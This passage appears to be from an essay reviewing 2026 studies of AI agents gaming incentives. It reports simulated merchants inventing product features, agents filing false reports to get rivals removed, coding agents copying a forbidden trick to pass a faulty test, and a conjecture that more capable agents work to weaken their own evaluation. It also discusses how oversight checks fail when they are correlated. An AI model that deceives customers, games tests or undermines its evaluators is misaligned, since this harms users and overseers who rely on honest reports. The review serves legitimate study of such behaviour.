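A more direct test of whether a trained model weighs the future is to give it a reputation that gaming can damage. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, did this with AI merchants that wrote product listings in a simulated marketplace. A merchant could win sales by inventing features, such as a certification the product didn't have. Misled customers sometimes complained, which lowered the merchant's reputation and therefore its sales in later rounds. The reputation recovered gradually if complaints stopped, so the penalty persisted, much like the auditor's.

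The platform never learned which claims were false. It ignored complaint rates up to about 7.5%, since even honest merchants might receive that many complaints by mistake, and penalized merchants with higher rates. The penalty was heavier for merchants with high reputations because Yang and colleagues assume that customers of a trusted seller complain less.

The researchers tested Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash over six rounds, with 30 merchants in each of 30 simulated markets, and measured gaming as the share of added features that the product's record did not support. None of the four models is close to the strongest models of late 2026.

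| Penalty | Note to the merchant | Reduction in invented features |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | Starting point |
| No | General advice to review its work | −0.04 to 0.02 |
| Yes | General advice to review its work | About 0, compared with the row above |
| Yes | Warning after its reputation fell | 0.57 and 0.62 (open models), 0.17 and 0.34 (closed models), compared with the second row |

(The last row is for a version in which the warning stayed in place after the reputation recovered.)

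The third row is the cleanest test of the theory, and the merchants don't behave as it predicts. They were told to maximise long-run sales and could see their reputation and sales each round, yet the penalty made almost no difference. Nobody had told them that inventing features lowered their reputation, so perhaps they didn't make the connection. When the researchers explained the connection in every round, the merchants often wrote about correcting themselves but still invented about half of the features they added.

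Yang and colleagues interpret the last row as self-interested honesty, meaning that the merchants lie when there is no penalty but stop when lying reduces their sales. The warning's wording suggests a simpler explanation, that the merchants were following instructions. The warning described how the merchant's reputation and sales had fallen after a change to its listing and had recovered only once it reversed that change, and it included the order "do NOT reintroduce that change now". The general advice contained no such order, so comparing the two doesn't rule out this explanation. A fairer comparison would send the same warning to merchants that faced no penalty.

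A separate part of the study provides better evidence that models respond to consequences. The researchers tried six ways of asking for honesty, and only one made a large difference. It warned that buyers would complain, the merchant's reputation would fall and a penalty would follow. With this warning, the rate of invention under pressure to win sales dropped to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, but stayed at 81% for Gemma and 72% for Llama. Since the other five wordings also asked for honesty, the mention of consequences probably contributed to the drop in the first two models. However, those models were responding to a written threat, not to a loss they had experienced.

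The merchants also calculated badly. The researchers told some of them that the platform did not penalize a small rate of complaints and asked them to stay just below it. An agent that could work out the best strategy would have caused very little harm (a rate of 0.023, where 1 means that every buyer was misled). The models overshot, inventing 47% to 77% of their added features, and lost their reputations. Under the researchers' penalty, the harm was between 0.24 and 0.35.

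The penalty could still protect buyers from a merchant that didn't change its behaviour, because fewer people bought from merchants with bad reputations. Honest merchants kept all their sales, compared with 91% under a strong penalty that made no allowance for mistaken complaints.

### Removing agents that break the rules

A community can also exclude agents that cheat. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated three communities: marketing agents competing for votes on social media, chatbots competing for users, and fishing companies sharing a lake. Each simulation ran for 15 rounds. Agents could report one another for breaking the rules, and a removed agent earned nothing from then on.

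The main experiments used Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. Half of the agents were well behaved and half were not. Some of the badly behaved agents had instructions to win at all costs, and others had extra training on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations.

When a single report was enough to remove an agent, the bad agents reported good ones to get them removed. In the social media and chatbot simulations, the specially trained bad agents got good agents removed nearly as fast as bad agents were. Ye and Steinhardt then tried four stricter systems. In the first, a small AI model checked each report. The second also removed any agent whose report failed the check. The last two gave each agent a reliability score, which determined how much its reports counted.

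The simpler reliability score starts at 2/3 and becomes

(2 + true reports) / (3 + true reports + false reports).

An agent can make up for each false report with two true ones. In the stricter version, the first false report counts several times over, the second counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. If the first counts as three, an agent needs 6 true reports to restore its score after one false report, 18 after two and 36 after three. Each further false report is therefore harder to make up for, whereas the provider's shrinking deposit made each further offence cheaper.

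The table shows how well each system separated the two groups when the bad agents were specially trained. A value of 1 means the system did no better than removing agents at random.

| System | Social media | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every report leads to removal | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Reports are checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Failed reports remove the reporter | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
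| Reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Reliability score with rising penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

The last system came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent. Removing the reporter worked very well against agents that made false reports constantly, but it also removed good agents that had made an honest mistake.

These figures measure how well a system removes bad agents, not whether the threat of removal makes agents behave. Removing reporters also cut the cost of checking by about a third in the social media and chatbot simulations with specially trained agents. Agents may have become more careful, but the cost would also fall if the most frequent reporters were gone.

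Ye and Steinhardt see signs that the agents report strategically. The specially trained agents made many false reports in the social media and chatbot simulations, where an agent gains by removing any rival. Their reports were mostly accurate in the fishing simulation, where an agent gains by removing whoever is emptying the lake. But fishing agents could also see what everyone had caught, so offenders may just have been easier to identify.

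The rate of false reports did not change significantly with the size of the group, even though removing one rival is worth more in a group of 16 than in a group of 64. This result fits less well with careful calculation. The rate did rise with the amount of bad training data, which suggests a general disposition more than a judgement about each case.

### Copying a cheat that failed

In the theory, catching one agent cheating should deter others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents in which this deterrent was weak. The agents solved programming problems that included one faulty test. Correct code failed this test, and agents could pass it only by using a trick that the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test.

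When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, but 94% did once they could see a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the team's record also cheated, although the cheat they saw was nearly always marked as rejected. Adding a line about an audit that had reversed an earlier acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

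The payoffs make this weaker evidence against any weighing of consequences than it seems. Vaid changed the label on the cheat but did not add a later loss for the agents that copied it. Correct code also failed the faulty test, so an agent that cared only about passing had little to lose by trying the trick, even with a tiny chance of success. Rejection without a lasting penalty corresponds to a high q and an L of zero, which wouldn't deter the manager much either.

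Some of the results suggest that the agents were responding to their chances of success. Agents copied the same cheat far more often when it was labeled as accepted by the system. Of the agents that saw six honest teammates fail and saw no cheating, 14% cheated, compared with none of those that saw an empty record. When lone agents read a sentence explaining that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not get the sentence. Vaid suggests that agents take acceptance as permission, which would explain the effect of the labels without any calculation, and that a teammate's cheat shows an agent how to cheat.

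Other results point more clearly to habit or imitation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% cheated on the next, even though that problem's record was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. The difference nearly vanished when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Cheating did not always carry over to the next problem. In networks of 256 agents, it spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

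Warnings from honest teammates reduced cheating even though they carried no penalty. When agents could see one cheat, 61 of 80 cheated. That number fell to 12 after one warning and to 2 after a second. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, although it faced the same test and the same accepted cheat as the other models. Because the incentives were the same, training is the most likely explanation for the difference in behaviour.

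### A bound on gaming and its assumptions

Two theoretical papers make more general claims. Su offers a limit on how much an agent can game when several independent checks examine its work. If three checks each catch half of all false claims, a false claim escapes all three with probability

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125.

Su's proof limits the chance that a false claim of success escapes the checks. It doesn't establish Su's conclusion that at most 12.5% of the agent's claims of success can be false. Suppose an agent makes 100 claims, 80 of them false, and the checks miss 10 of the 80, or 12.5%. False claims are then 80% of all claims and a third of those that get through.

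Once the agent's incentives are included, more checks can matter a great deal, but they do so by turning the average gain from a false claim into a loss. Suppose the agent gains 10 from an undetected false claim and loses 10 from a detected one. With a single check that catches 40%, a false claim gains 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, so the agent makes one whenever it can, while Su's limit would be 60%. With two independent checks of the same strength, the chance of detection is 64% and a false claim loses 2.8 on average, so the agent makes none, though Su's limit would still allow 36%.

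The two checks also have to be independent. If both use the same log and miss the same claims, the second adds nothing and the agent still gains from making false claims. Su acknowledges that the result fails if the agent can influence which check it faces.

Su's own tests provide little evidence about the limit. In a simulation, replacing a review on several measures with one on a single measure raised the share of false claims only from 11.5% to 11.7%. In 240 runs with two real language models, between 0% and 1.7% of claims were false, so there was almost nothing to limit. Half of those runs included a statement that the model's bonus and continued employment depended on success. The statement had no detectable effect, but nothing really depended on success, and the models already solved three of the four kinds of task every time.

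Su also predicts that a longer relationship matters most when checks are weak. In the simulation, however, raising δ from 0 to 0.5 increased effort less with weak checks (2.2%) than with stronger ones (4.8%). Su explains that the simulated agents already had enough reason to work, so the simulation did not fairly test the prediction. Those agents also follow a formula that includes δ, so even a result that matched the prediction would not have shown that language models discount the future.

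### A capability threshold

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, conjecture that a weaker agent games the score within the limits of the evaluation, while an agent above some level of capability also works to make the evaluation itself less reliable. If they are right, a more capable agent could leave its principal worse off over some range of capability.

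The argument compares what an agent gains from ordinary work with what it gains from weakening the evaluation. The more an agent can already do, the less it gains from further ordinary work, and at some point weakening the evaluation may bring more. This assumes that evaluators become less able to judge agents' work as it gets more complex, and that agents will deliberately put effort into making that happen. Wang and Huang call the first assumption plausible but not undeniable. They also have not shown in general that the better use of effort changes only once as agents become more capable. If it could change back, there would be no single threshold.

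Wang and Huang's model covers one period, so it has no discount factor and no lasting penalty. They leave reputation and repeated dealings to future work. An agent that permanently weakened its evaluator would gain in every later round, but if an overseer caught it trying, it could lose in all of them. The conjecture leaves open whether a patient agent would care more about the gain or the possible loss.
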